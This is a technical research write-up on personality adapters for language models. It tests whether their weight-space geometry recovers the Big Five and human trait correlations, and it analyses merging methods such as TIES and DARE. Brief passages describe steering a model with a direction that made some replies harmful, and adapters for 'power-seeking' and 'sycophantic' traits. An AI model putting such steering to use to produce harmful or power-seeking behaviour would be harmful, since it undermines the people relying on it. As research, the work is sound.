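The most direct published test uses the persona-curvature project's 134 single-adjective adapters for Qwen3.5-4B. Psychologists found the Big Five by asking people to rate themselves or others on many adjectives, then looking for groups of adjectives whose ratings rose and fell together. The project looked for groups of adjectives using cosines instead of correlations between ratings.

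*Factor analysis of the adapter Gram* describes the method. It starts from R, the table of cosines between every pair of adapters after subtraction of the mean delta. Factor analysis approximates this table as

R ≈ LLᵀ + U

L has one row for each adjective and one column for each factor. Its entries, called loadings, measure how strongly each adjective is linked to each factor. U is a diagonal matrix holding what is unique to each adjective.

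The program first estimates how much of each adapter's variance the others share and puts these estimates on the diagonal of R. It takes the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as factors, uses them to improve the estimates, and repeats this until the estimates stop changing much. Many sets of loadings fit equally well, so a final step, called rotation, searches for a set in which each adjective loads mainly on one or two factors. The project used a rotation that allows factors to correlate, though the largest correlation between two factors was only 0.28.

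The project chose to extract five factors so that it could compare them with the Big Five. These five explain about 32% of an average adapter's variance. A common method for setting the number of factors keeps only those larger than the factors found in random data, but it requires a sample size, and the 134 weight changes are not a sample of respondents. Depending on the size assumed, the method kept between 5 and 14 factors, and the project's preferred assumption gave 9.

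#### Tucker's congruence

To compare a factor with a Big Five trait, the project used Tucker's congruence coefficient:

φ = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ is the factor's loading for adjective i, and bᵢ is the loading it would have if the factor matched the trait perfectly. For agreeableness, bᵢ is 1 for words such as "kind", −1 for words such as "unkind", and 0 for words that belong to other traits. The coefficient is also a cosine, between the two lists of loadings. By convention, 0.85 indicates a fair match and 0.95 indicates that the factors are equivalent.

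The table gives each factor's congruence with each trait, as reported in *Personality in weight space*. Intellect is the name for openness in the adjective set the project used. Fearful withdrawal is named for its low end, so a positive number means the trait goes with the factor's bold end.

| Factor | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Emotional stability | Intellect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
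| Warmth | −0.05 | 0.66 | −0.11 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Competence | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Fearful withdrawal | 0.34 | −0.09 | 0.02 | 0.41 | −0.02 |
| Arousal | 0.54 | 0.08 | −0.17 | −0.35 | −0.03 |
| Imagination | 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.14 | −0.09 | 0.68 |

Each trait is the best match for a different factor, which would be unlikely by chance, but no match reaches a coefficient of 0.85. The square of the coefficient is the share of a factor's squared loadings that the trait accounts for. Even in the best match, intellect accounts for only 47% of imagination's squared loadings, whereas a coefficient of 0.85 would correspond to 72%.

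Two of the factors mix extraversion with emotional stability. One contrasts bold, calm words with timid, fearful ones, and the other contrasts excitable, talkative words with quiet, unemotional ones. This could be partly due to how the program rotated the factors. If the two loading vectors are roughly perpendicular and of about equal length, rotating them towards the human traits could raise the matches to about 0.64 for extraversion and 0.53 for emotional stability. That would be a clear improvement, but still well short of a fair match.

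The ten Big Five adapters that the project retrained from the *Persona Cartography* descriptions show a similar pattern. Both openness adapters were closest to imagination, both conscientiousness adapters to competence, both extraversion adapters to arousal and both agreeableness adapters to warmth, with the correct sign each time. But the high-neuroticism adapter was closest to fearful withdrawal, while the low-neuroticism adapter was closest to low arousal, and its nearest adjective was "imperturbable". The low-neuroticism adapter therefore seems to make this model less neurotic by making it less excitable, which is not quite the opposite of making it fearful.

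### The training text as a rival explanation

The factors may come from the training text rather than from anything the model had already learned about people. The teacher model's replies for "kind" and "warm" probably resembled each other because the words have similar meanings, and adapters trained on similar replies will be similar too.

The persona-curvature project tested this on its earlier collection of 100 adapters for Qwen2.5-3B. It ran the same factor analysis on the adapters and on the text vectors for their training replies (preferred minus rejected). The table gives the best congruence for each trait, as reported in the persona-curvature wiki.

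| Trait | Adapters | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.714 | 0.772 |
| Agreeableness | 0.818 | 0.801 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.740 | 0.746 |
| Emotional stability | 0.704 | 0.593 |
| Intellect | 0.772 | 0.745 |
| Average | 0.750 | 0.731 |

On average, the adapters did no better than the text. They did noticeably better only on emotional stability, the trait with the most unbalanced set of adjectives. When the project trained another 100 adapters on the same replies, starting from a different model, Qwen3-4B, the average was 0.742, again almost the same as the text.

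The control adapters for the newer collection also suggest that the pattern comes from the training text. Factor analysis of the permuted set, in which the adjectives had swapped training data, found eight factors, but they matched the Big Five no better than chance. When the project relabelled each adapter by the data it was trained on, the original factors came back with congruences of 0.98 to 1.00. In a separate test, described in *Scoring training data*, the project used gradients to measure how strongly each adjective's data would push the model towards each of the 134 adapters. Every adjective's data pushed most strongly towards its own adapter.

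One result suggests that the preference pairs are not the only possible source of this arrangement. When the unmodified Qwen model was prompted with each adjective's description, the adjectives' positions on the warmth factor in its activations correlated at 0.92 with their positions in the weights. For the other four factors, the correlations were 0.81 to 0.83. The model can produce much the same arrangement without any trait training. But the teacher that wrote the training pairs also wrote the descriptions, so the arrangement may still come from the meanings of the words.

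The structure is just as human under this explanation, because the Big Five also came from trait words. Psychologists assumed that a language would have words for the differences between people that matter most. When people rate someone as both kind and warm, part of the correlation comes from the meanings of the words, and the adapters may have picked up that part. But given the text test, the five factors can't be used as evidence that the weights contain knowledge of personality that isn't already in the training text.

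### How the five traits relate to each other

Recovering the Big Five also tests only indirectly whether the cosines follow human trait correlations. It shows that adapters for "kind" and "warm" belong together, but human trait correlations are between broad traits, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. "Kind" and "organised" have little meaning in common, yet kind people are somewhat more likely to be organised. If the weights followed that pattern, the result would be much harder to explain by the meanings of individual words.

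For the earlier collection, the project reported these cosines between its high-minus-low trait directions, with neuroticism reversed:

| Pair | Same broad factor in people? | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness and emotional stability | Yes (stability) | 0.58 |
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | Yes (stability) | 0.26 |
| Extraversion and intellect | Yes (plasticity) | 0.23 |
| Conscientiousness and intellect | No | 0.58 |
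| Agreeableness and intellect | No | 0.42 |

Extraversion's cosines with the other three traits were also no higher than 0.23. The positive signs fit the human pattern, but the order of the cosines does not fit it well. In people, openness correlates most strongly with extraversion, whereas in these adapters intellect aligns with conscientiousness and agreeableness, and extraversion is nearly independent of the other traits.

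Most of this overlap comes from the largest direction in the collection, which had "steady", "careful" and "helpful" at one end and "unintelligent", "sloppy" and "careless" at the other. Its cosine was 0.87 with conscientiousness, 0.82 with intellect and 0.59 with agreeableness. If conscientiousness and intellect had only this direction in common, their cosine would be 0.87 × 0.82 = 0.71, which is more than the actual 0.58. The same is true of the other two pairs among these three traits. With this general contrast between good and bad qualities removed, the three traits point slightly away from each other.

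The resemblance to the general factor in people is striking, and it raises the same question of whether the factor is real or just a matter of evaluation. With a model, one can test this by adding the direction to the weights. When the project added it towards the bad end, at four times the length of one adapter, about 12% of replies were coherent and judged harmful. A comparison direction of the same length produced none. The direction therefore affects behaviour and is more than a pattern in how the teacher evaluated words. The 12% may overstate the harm, because adding an extraversion factor produced the same score although it made the model manic rather than malicious.

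The general factor depends on the method, as it does in psychology. After rotation, the strongest match with a list of good and bad traits fell from 0.82 to 0.57. A factor that perfectly matched one Big Five trait would score 0.45 on the same test, because each trait has a good and a bad end.

The cosine between agreeableness and conscientiousness is negative in the newer collection of 134 adapters, whereas it was 0.26 in the earlier collection and the correlation in people is positive. *Factors and axes* reports that the newer collection's largest direction has a cosine of 0.82 with agreeableness and −0.70 with conscientiousness. The two traits are therefore 35° and 134° from that direction, so they must be at least 99° apart, which makes the cosine between them negative.

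The model, the teacher's replies and the training objective all changed between the two collections, so it is hard to say which caused the reversal. But human correlations are a poor guide to the cosines if the cosine between agreeableness and conscientiousness, which are clearly related in people, can change sign from one recipe to another. The negative cosine may also describe this model's behaviour better, since the agreeableness amplifier in the retrained Big Five adapters also lowered conscientiousness.

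### Values and Schwartz's circle

Psychology has a more specific prediction for values than for traits. Shalom Schwartz arranged ten basic values in a circle according to which ones people can easily pursue together:

self-direction → stimulation → hedonism → achievement → power → security → conformity → tradition → benevolence → universalism → (back to self-direction)

Neighbouring values support each other, and values on opposite sides conflict. Someone who cares a lot about tradition tends to care less about stimulation, and someone who puts power first tends to give lower priority to universalism (concern for all people and for nature).

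If the deltas for ten values were evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours would be 36° apart and have a cosine of 0.81. The cosine would fall to 0.31, −0.31 and −0.81 for values two, three and four steps apart, and to −1 for opposites. Real cosines would be much closer to zero because each delta also contains a component that the others don't share, but they should fall in the same order. Ten values make 45 pairs, which would allow a stronger test than the ten pairs of Big Five traits.

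Before comparing the cosines with human trait correlations, one would have to subtract the mean delta to remove the part the deltas share. Schwartz recommends a similar correction for people, subtracting each person's average rating from their ratings, because what matters is which values someone ranks above others.

The persona-curvature project trained 148 extra adapters for Qwen2.5-3B that might help test whether Schwartz's values form a circle. It used words from several lists, including Schwartz's, but its purpose was to test whether a network could predict an adapter from its description. The lists were also unreliable, since only 45 of the 152 candidate words came from sources the project had retrieved, and the rest came from a language model's memory.

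The nearest results concern traits that matter for AI safety. *Weight-space geometry* mentions four preregistered predictions about where adapters for "sycophantic", "obsequious", "power-seeking" and "corrigible" (willing to accept correction) would lie, of which two held and two failed. This mixed record of guessing the geometry of value-like traits from the meanings of their names gives little reason to assume that value deltas will form a circle.

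A circle in the cosines would also need the text control, because the training text might form the same circle before any training. Replies that honour family custom and replies that seek novelty, for example, already read like opposites.

### The missing comparison

The ten deltas that Sun and colleagues made from BIG5-CHAT would be enough to test directly whether the cosines follow human trait correlations. Subtracting each low-pole delta from its high-pole counterpart would give five directions, and one could compare the ten cosines between them with the ten human correlations.

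Five traits form only ten pairs, so a match could easily arise by chance. The pairs also aren't independent, because each trait appears in four of them. A suitable test would shuffle the trait names in all 120 possible ways and count how many orderings match the human correlations at least as well as the true one. The smallest p-value this test can give is 1 in 120, so it could detect a strong match but probably not a weak one.

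The comparison would need at least two controls. The first is to retrain the deltas with the data in a different order, which would show how much the ten cosines vary by chance. The second is to embed the BIG5-CHAT replies and calculate the same ten cosines from the embeddings. If those cosines matched the human correlations just as well, the weights would have added no information beyond the text.

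The correlations among the Big Five scores of the Facebook users behind BIG5-CHAT may be a better human benchmark for these deltas than the meta-analysis, because they would be closer to what the model could have learned. Repeating the test with human correlations that exclude the halo factor would help show whether the weights reflect how people behave or how they describe themselves.

The 100 Big Five adjectives in the persona-curvature collection would allow a much more powerful test. They form 4,950 pairs, and 4,000 of these combine adjectives from different traits. A researcher could correlate people's self-ratings on each of these 4,000 pairs and test whether the human correlations predict the adapters' cosines after controlling for the similarity of the training text. If they do, the weights would contain information about how traits go together in people beyond what the text similarities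 capture.

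## Whether TIES and DARE keep combined traits distinct

If trait deltas overlap in ways that are hard to predict, a developer may prefer to reduce the interference while combining them. TIES and DARE are widely used methods for doing this, and neither needs any training. Sun and colleagues tried both on their five-trait mixtures. DARE made the traits follow their coefficients somewhat more closely. TIES made no difference on Llama and did much worse than a plain sum on Qwen.

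Neither TIES nor DARE removes the component that all the deltas share. TIES averages that component, and where two deltas change a weight in opposite directions, it keeps one change and discards the other. DARE adds random noise, which lowers the cosine similarity between deltas without removing the shared component.

### How TIES works

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, argued that averaging deltas loses information in two ways. A weight that matters for one task may barely change for the others, so the average shrinks the important change. Two tasks may also move the same weight in opposite directions, so their changes cancel. Their method has three steps:

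1. **Trim.** In each delta, keep the k% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the trimmed entries and take the sign of the total.
3. **Merge.** For each weight, average the non-zero entries that have the elected sign and ignore the others.

TIES then multiplies the result by a coefficient λ and adds it to the starting weights. The table shows an invented example with four weights, in which TIES keeps the largest half of each delta.

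| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion delta | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Agreeableness delta | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Extraversion, trimmed | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreeableness, trimmed | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | + | none | none |
| TIES result | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain sum | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Both traits change weight 1 in the same direction, so TIES keeps the average of their changes. They change weight 2 in opposite directions, and extraversion's change is slightly larger, so TIES keeps all of it and none of agreeableness's. The result has a cosine of 0.88 with the extraversion delta but only 0.15 with the agreeableness delta, compared with 0.84 and 0.70 for the plain sum. Raising λ would not restore agreeableness's lost change, because λ multiplies every entry equally.

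The example with four weights exaggerates the problem. Across billions of weights, each trait's delta would set the sign at some of the conflicting weights, and the delta with the larger norm would set it at more. But sign conflicts are common even between deltas that point in partly similar directions. If two deltas have a cosine similarity of 0.3 and normally distributed entries, their signs disagree at about 40% of the weights.

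With TIES, the effect of one trait's coefficient also depends on the other traits' coefficients. If agreeableness's coefficient in the example rises from 1 to 1.5, its change to weight 2 becomes −0.6, which outweighs extraversion's 0.5, so the merged entry jumps from 0.5 to −0.6. In a real model, different weights would flip at different coefficients, so the overall change would be gradual, but raising agreeableness would still remove part of the extraversion delta. The merging rule itself causes this interference. Sun's mixtures could not reveal the problem because all five deltas in a mixture had the same coefficient.

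In the best case, though, TIES would solve the over-counting problem. Suppose the shared part c and the five trait parts each occupy different weights. All five deltas agree on the weights in c, so TIES averages them and c appears once. Only one delta changes the weights in each trait part, so that part survives whole:

plain sum: 5c + t₁ + … + t₅  
TIES: c + t₁ + … + t₅

How close real trait deltas come to this depends on how much their trait parts fall on the same weights.

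The original experiments give some reason to doubt the value of the sign election. With tuned settings, TIES beat plain summing on every model Yadav and colleagues tried, by 0.7 points on a small T5 language model and 3.6 points on a larger one. They then removed one step at a time from a merge of eleven small adapters. Leaving out the sign election lowered the score by 1.1 points, while fixing λ, which scales the merged change, at 1 instead of tuning it lowered the score by 5.2, so scaling the change correctly mattered more than resolving conflicts.

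"TIES-Merging: Resolving Interference When Merging Models" also tests replacing the elected signs with those from a model trained on all eleven tasks at once. Accuracy rose from 66.4% to 72.0%, close to the jointly trained model's 73.1%, so the election must often pick a worse sign than joint training would. For traits, the better signs would have to come from a model trained to show all the traits together, and summing deltas is meant to avoid that training.

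### How DARE works

DARE stands for "drop and rescale". Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set each entry of a delta to zero with probability p and divided the remaining entries by 1 − p:

δ̂ = (1 − m) ∘ δ / (1 − p)

Here m is a random list of ones and zeros, with a one wherever DARE drops an entry. With p = 0.5, the extraversion delta from the example might become (1.2, 0, 0, 0.8) and the agreeableness delta (0, −0.8, 0.4, 0). Their sum is (1.2, −0.8, 0.4, 0.8), which looks quite unlike the plain sum. But each entry has an expected value of

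p × 0 + (1 − p) × δ/(1 − p) = δ

so the average over many random draws is exactly the plain sum. A single draw can work in a real model because each output of a layer adds up thousands of entries, and the random errors mostly cancel.

Yu and colleagues found that they could often drop 90% of a delta's entries with little effect on performance. They could drop 99% for a mathematics model with 70 billion parameters, but not for the versions with 7 and 13 billion. The method works only when the weight changes are small. When the team measured a coding model's delta from a more distant starting model, dropping just 10% of the entries reduced its score on a programming test from 63.4% to zero.

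#### Why a lower cosine can mislead

DARE usually drops different entries from each delta, which makes the deltas look less alike. For two deltas with independent random masks, the expected inner product does not change, but the expected squared lengths grow:

E[δ̂₁ · δ̂₂] = δ₁ · δ₂  
E[‖δ̂₁‖²] = ‖δ₁‖² / (1 − p)

With billions of entries, the cosine will be very close to

cos(δ̂₁, δ̂₂) ≈ (1 − p) cos(δ₁, δ₂)

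At a drop rate of p = 0.5, DARE reduces a cosine of 0.3 between two deltas to 0.15. The part the deltas share keeps its full strength, and the cosine falls only because DARE adds random noise to each delta. At this drop rate, the noise is as long as the delta itself.

In the earlier example of five unit-length deltas with cosines of 0.3, the plain sum has a squared length of 11, of which the shared component makes up 7.5. DARE with p = 0.5 raises the squared length to 16 by adding 5 of noise. This lowers the shared component's proportion from 68% to 47%, but the component still measures 7.5. If it damages the model, it can do just as much damage after DARE.

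DARE does not reduce interference to second order either. The cross term from the Taylor expansion, δ₁ᵀHδ₂, keeps the same expected value when the masks are independent:

E[δ̂₁ᵀHδ̂₂] = δ₁ᵀHδ₂

The change is in each delta's own curvature term, which exists even when no other delta is present. Any benefit to a mixture must therefore come from something other than a smaller average cross term, such as higher-order effects or a favorable random draw.

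### What happened with five traits

Sun and colleagues added one delta for each Big Five trait, using the same 32 combinations and low coefficients as in their plain sums. They set DARE's drop rate to 0.5 and TIES's trim rate to 0.7, which by their definition keeps the largest 70% of entries.

The table shows the average correlation between a trait's intended setting and its measured score. The interview columns use GPT-4o's ratings of the model's answers, and the free-text columns use word counts from its self-introductions.

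| Method | Llama, interview | Qwen, interview | Llama, free text | Qwen, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.575 | 0.548 | 0.180 | 0.192 |
| TIES | 0.577 | 0.313 | 0.209 | 0.103 |
| Sum with DARE | 0.646 | 0.613 | 0.304 | 0.242 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.623 | 0.608 | 0.282 | 0.248 |
| Changing selected neurons | 0.429 | 0.327 | 0.209 | 0.231 |
| Prompt with adjectives | 0.834 | 0.883 | 0.289 | 0.364 |
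| Prompt with trait descriptions | 0.888 | 0.922 | 0.194 | 0.186 |

Prompting was by far the best method in the interviews. Part of its advantage may come from its wider range of settings, since a wider range raises a correlation by itself. A prompt could ask for anything from "very" introverted to "very" extraverted, while the cap of 0.4 on the coefficients kept the summed personalities mild. The prompts also gave the model trait adjectives before it answered questions about those traits.

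In free text, DARE narrowly beat the adjective prompt on Llama, but not on Qwen. It beat the prompt with longer trait descriptions on both models, although that prompt did best in the interviews. All these correlations are weak. Even at DARE's 0.304 on Llama, the setting accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the word scores.

As with the plain sums, the correlations do not measure effects on other traits. The improvement with DARE is therefore evidence of better control over each trait, but it does not show that the traits became more distinct.

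### Why DARE may have helped

Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to less interference between parameters. The calculations above make that doubtful, since DARE leaves the shared component and the average cross term unchanged. Their comparison suggests a few other explanations.

Tuning probably contributed to DARE's gain over the plain sum. The team tried five drop rates with the coefficients fixed at 0.4 and chose one by the same kind of correlation they later reported. The plain sum had no comparable setting to tune, so the comparison favours DARE. But they seem to have tuned on Llama, and the gain on Qwen was almost as large (0.065, compared with 0.071 on Llama), so tuning is unlikely to explain all of it.

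DARE's average gain could also be due to chance. With 128 mixtures, the standard error of a single trait's correlation is about 0.06, nearly as large as that gain. But DARE raised the correlation for nine of the ten combinations of trait and model, all except openness on Llama. These ten results are not independent, because each set of mixtures provides five of them. If the team also used the same random mask for a delta in every mixture, a lucky mask could have improved many mixtures at once.

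A simple increase in strength is less likely, because DARE keeps the expected size of every trait change the same. The noise it adds makes the total change to the weights about 21% longer in the example with cosines of 0.3. This noise might loosen the model's usual assistant manner and let more of its personality show. However, when Zhu and colleagues added a random direction to a code delta, the two barely interacted, so random noise may have little effect of any kind.

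A small experiment could distinguish these explanations. If all five deltas use the same random mask, applying DARE to each delta and adding the results is the same as applying DARE once to the plain sum, and the cosines between the deltas stay about the same. If DARE helps by separating the deltas, only different masks should improve the correlations. Separation does not explain the improvement if a shared mask works equally well. Repeating both versions with several random draws would show how much of the gain is due to chance.

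### Why TIES did badly on Qwen

TIES lowered the correlation for all five traits on Qwen. The largest drop was for neuroticism, from 0.626 with the plain sum to 0.199 with TIES. Applying DARE before TIES raised the neuroticism correlation to 0.733.

Yu and colleagues had seen a similar collapse and recovery when they merged an instruction-following model with a coding model. With TIES alone, the merged model solved none of the problems on two programming tests. With DARE applied first, it solved 18% of the problems on one and 26% on the other. The researchers suggest that TIES's trimming step removes small changes that the model needs. DARE sets many of the changes to zero first, so TIES trims those instead.

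This explanation is weaker for the trait deltas, because trimming the smallest 30% of their entries should do little harm even without DARE. If a delta's entries are normally distributed, the smallest 30% make up only about 1.5% of its squared length. DARE with a drop rate of 0.5 does prevent this loss, since about half the entries are then zero and keeping the largest 70% removes only zeros.

A more plausible cause is that TIES made the traits too weak. Suppose every entry of the five deltas is +1 or −1 at random. The elected sign agrees with a given trait 11 times in 16 and opposes it 5 times in 16. Each trait therefore appears at only

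(11 − 5)/16 = 0.375

of the strength that its coefficient would give it in a plain sum. At a coefficient of 0.4, that is 0.15 of a full trait delta. By the earlier formula for a narrower range, this would lower Qwen's correlation from 0.548 to about 0.24, not far from the actual 0.313.

Low strength can't be the whole explanation, because the same calculation predicts a similar fall on Llama, where TIES had no effect. It also predicts only a slight recovery with DARE, to about 0.31, but the correlation rose to 0.608. Llama's trait changes might fall on different weights more often, which would bring TIES closer to its best case. Counting the sign conflicts in both sets of deltas would test this without running either model.

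The difference may also come from training. The Qwen runs used twice the learning rate and half the batch size of the Llama runs, so their deltas may be larger or distributed differently. If so, a trim rate and coefficient range that suited Llama might not suit Qwen.

Other experiments confirm that the scale of a TIES merge matters. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) describes a merge of four specialised models in which TIES kept 36% of their gains at λ = 0.5, 64% at λ = 1 and 76% at λ = 1.5. A plain average kept 52%, so TIES could look worse or better than averaging depending on λ alone. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which uses merging to preserve safety in fine-tuned models, found that TIES usually moved the merged model back towards the original, as one would expect if the merged change were too small.

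A fair test on traits would therefore tune λ separately for each method, instead of using the coefficient range that suits a plain sum. If TIES counts the shared component only once, it might work with coefficients well above 0.4. The range that Sun and colleagues used could not test this.

### Newer methods for removing overlap

The choice between plain summing, TIES and DARE often makes little difference on ordinary skills. Wang and colleagues compared the three on six Llama and Gemma models, and the methods' average scores on any one model differed by at most 0.9 points out of 100. Newer methods are designed to separate the deltas by working with whole directions in a weight matrix instead of single entries.

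Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) explain and test TSV-Merge, a common starting point, in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. TSV-Merge breaks each delta into directions ranked by strength. With five deltas, it keeps the strongest fifth of the directions in each, turns them as little as possible to make them all perpendicular, and rebuilds one weight change from them. *Model Merging in the Essential Subspace* (2026) gives the more important directions extra weight before this rotation so that the rotation preserves them better.

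*No Task Left Behind* (2025) starts with the directions common to all the tasks. It then adds directions specific to each task, keeps them perpendicular to the common ones, and makes the combined directions perpendicular to each other. A related method, Iso-C, gives every direction in the summed change the same strength. That may help balance several skills, but it suits traits poorly because a user may want them at different strengths, such as strong extraversion and slight agreeableness.

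Results on language models are discouraging so far. For each of four language models, Hitit and colleagues merged groups of different sizes from twelve public fine-tuned versions, many with overlapping or conflicting aims. The table shows the average change in accuracy across 16 benchmarks, compared with the starting model, after merging all twelve.

| Method | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
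| Plain sum | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −5.36 |

The size of the weight changes may again explain the results. TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved the weights much further from the starting model than the other methods did, while the team ran TIES with a coefficient of only 0.1. The benchmarks tested knowledge and reasoning, not whether a method keeps personalities distinct, but the results do suggest that making overlapping deltas perpendicular can make a model less competent.

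#### Subtracting the shared directions

Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, come closest to testing the removal of shared content on something like personality. For each delta W in a layer, they find the output directions it can change and construct a projection P that keeps only those directions. Multiplying the projections for several deltas leaves a direction almost unchanged only if all of them can change it. The team treats directions that keep more than 85% of their length as shared and splits the delta into two parts:

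W_shared = P_shared W  
W_unique = W − P_shared W

One team tested adding only the unique parts of each adapter on an image generator, using three adapters for animation styles and one for pixel art. An artistic style, like a trait, affects the whole output whatever the subject. When the team added all four complete adapters at a coefficient of 1, the image quality dropped and the pixel art disappeared. Adding only the unique parts kept all four styles visible. This is encouraging for traits, but the evidence is only example images, with no measurements of how strongly each style appeared.

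The team also tested subtracting an unwanted behaviour from a language model. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on toxic text, then removed from its delta the directions it shared with seven unrelated fine-tuned models. The table compares subtracting the whole delta with subtracting only the part that remained.

| Model | Toxicity score | Average on four ability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 79.1 | 35.9 |
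| Whole delta subtracted | 73.1 | 31.5 |
| Unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 34.2 |

The unique part reduced toxicity far more and did less damage. For the trait deltas, removing the shared part first might let a subtraction affect the trait without suppressing the model's conversational manner.

The method would need some changes to work on Sun's deltas. Training all the weights usually changes every output direction at least slightly, so the projections would classify everything as shared unless one first discarded the weak directions. Rank-64 adapters avoid this problem in large matrices.

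The choice of deltas to compare also matters, because the projections ignore signs. If high and low extraversion are exact opposites, their deltas change the same output directions, and the method would remove the whole trait as shared content. Comparing only one pole of each trait would avoid this mistake, but the method could still remove content that belongs to the traits, as with perpendicular steering directions.

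### Tests on values

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained separate models for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, three aims close to values. They then compared twelve merging methods that need no training, including TIES and DARE, with three ways of mixing the training data. Honesty here means avoiding false statements, so it depends on knowledge as well as values.

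They also introduced RESM, which extends TSV-Merge. It chooses how many directions to keep in each layer and gives more weight to deltas with many unusually large changes. RESM scored 1–3% better than earlier merging methods and 2–5% better than mixing the data. The weighting mattered more as they increased the number of merged models from three to twelve, because noise from the models' preference training accumulates. This suggests that large sets of value deltas may need similar weighting.

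RESM is better suited to finding one good overall balance than to offering separate controls. In each layer, the deltas' weights sum to 1, so giving more to honesty leaves less for helpfulness and harmlessness. Raising honesty alone would require overriding those weights. Better average performance on the three aims also doesn't show whether each delta affected only its own aim. Testing that would require changing one value's coefficient at a time and measuring all three aims.

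## How to test that combined traits remain distinguishable

If combined traits remain distinct, a judge who doesn't know which deltas a model contains can tell from its replies which traits it has and roughly how strong each is. Distinctness differs from additivity. Extraversion and agreeableness might each appear in a mixture at two-thirds of their usual strength, in which case their effects would not add, but a judge could still recognise both. Two deltas that changed behaviour in exactly the same way could have perfectly additive effects, yet nobody could tell which of them a model contained.

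### The table of effects

Testing naturally starts with a table that has a row for each delta and a column for each trait score. The diagonal cells show each delta's effect on its own trait, and the other cells show its effects on the other traits.

The persona-curvature project produced such a table for five axes built from its single-adjective adapters for Qwen3.5-4B. To make the extraversion axis, it averaged ten adapters for words such as "extraverted" and subtracted the average of ten for words such as "quiet". It then added the axis to the model or subtracted it, scaled to the length of one adapter. The table's values are percentages from *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)*, converted to approximate points on the judge's scale from 1 to 7.

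| Axis | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Emotional stability | Intellect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion added | **+1.4** | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Extraversion subtracted | **−0.8** | −0.1 | −1.1 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Agreeableness added | +0.7 | **+1.6** | −0.9 | +0.2 | −1.1 |
| Agreeableness subtracted | −0.6 | **−2.0** | −1.3 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Conscientiousness added | −0.4 | −0.6 | **+0.8** | +0.4 | −0.2 |
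| Conscientiousness subtracted | +0.2 | +0.1 | **−3.4** | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Stability added | −0.1 | +0.6 | −0.6 | **+0.6** | −0.6 |
| Stability subtracted | −0.4 | −1.7 | −1.6 | **−2.1** | −0.7 |
| Intellect added | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 | **+1.1** |
| Intellect subtracted | −0.2 | −0.4 | −1.9 | −0.4 | **−2.3** |

Two traits are hard to tell apart when their rows of score changes are nearly proportional. Subtracting extraversion and subtracting intellect both lower conscientiousness and intellect, and the two rows have a cosine similarity of 0.93. If effects scale with strength, subtracting intellect at about two-thirds strength would match subtracting extraversion to within 0.2 points on every score except extraversion.

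The formula that gave the coefficients for a desired change also estimates them from an observed one. If s₀ holds the starting scores, s the merged model's scores and M the table of effects, with a column for each delta, then

λ = M⁻¹(s − s₀)

Overlap between the deltas' effects makes this estimate more sensitive to scoring errors. Suppose an extraversion delta and a second delta each raise their own trait by 1 point and the other's by 0.8. If the judge scores extraversion 0.1 points too high, the estimated coefficient will be 0.28 too high for the extraversion delta and 0.22 too low for the other. If each delta raised the other's trait by only 0.2, those errors would shrink to 0.10 and 0.02.

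### Separating traits from methods

A large cross-trait number may mean that the model changed on both traits, or only that the judge links them. Psychologists have a standard way to separate these explanations. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointed out that every test score reflects both a trait and a method of measuring it. They proposed measuring several traits by several methods and correlating everything with everything else. Trustworthy scores should meet four conditions:

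1. Two methods agree about the same trait.
2. They agree more about the same trait than about different traits.
3. Their agreement about one trait is higher than the correlation between different traits measured by a single method.
4. The traits relate to each other in the same pattern whichever methods one uses.

One example used data on schoolchildren from 1934. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy scores on a word-association test. The classmates seem to have rated mostly their general impression of each child, a bias psychologists call the halo effect.

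With trait deltas, the subjects are merged models instead of children. A researcher could score each model with a blind judge and with a multiple-choice test. If the agreeableness delta raises extraversion scores on both, the model has probably become more outgoing. If it raises only the judge's score, the cause is more likely the judge. The researcher also knows each delta's coefficient, a ground truth that psychologists studying people lack.

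In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to personas set by prompts. They measured six narrow traits by questionnaire, by choices in everyday scenarios, and by free-text answers that another model scored. Across three datasets, different methods' scores for the same trait agreed more than scores for different traits in 63% to 75% of tests. That is a decent result, and some of the failures may have occurred because most of the prompts only implied the traits, for example through an earlier conversation. The same model produced all three kinds of answer, so a shared response style may have raised the agreement.

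Low correlations between different traits are weak evidence that the traits are distinct unless different methods agree on each trait. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared two automatic methods of inferring a psychological profile from text, and their scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average. Methods can also be too similar. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) compared two Big Five questionnaires across 18 models. Both questionnaires ask a model to rate statements about itself, so Campbell and Fiske would count their agreement as closer to reliability than validity.

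### Ten mixtures judged blind

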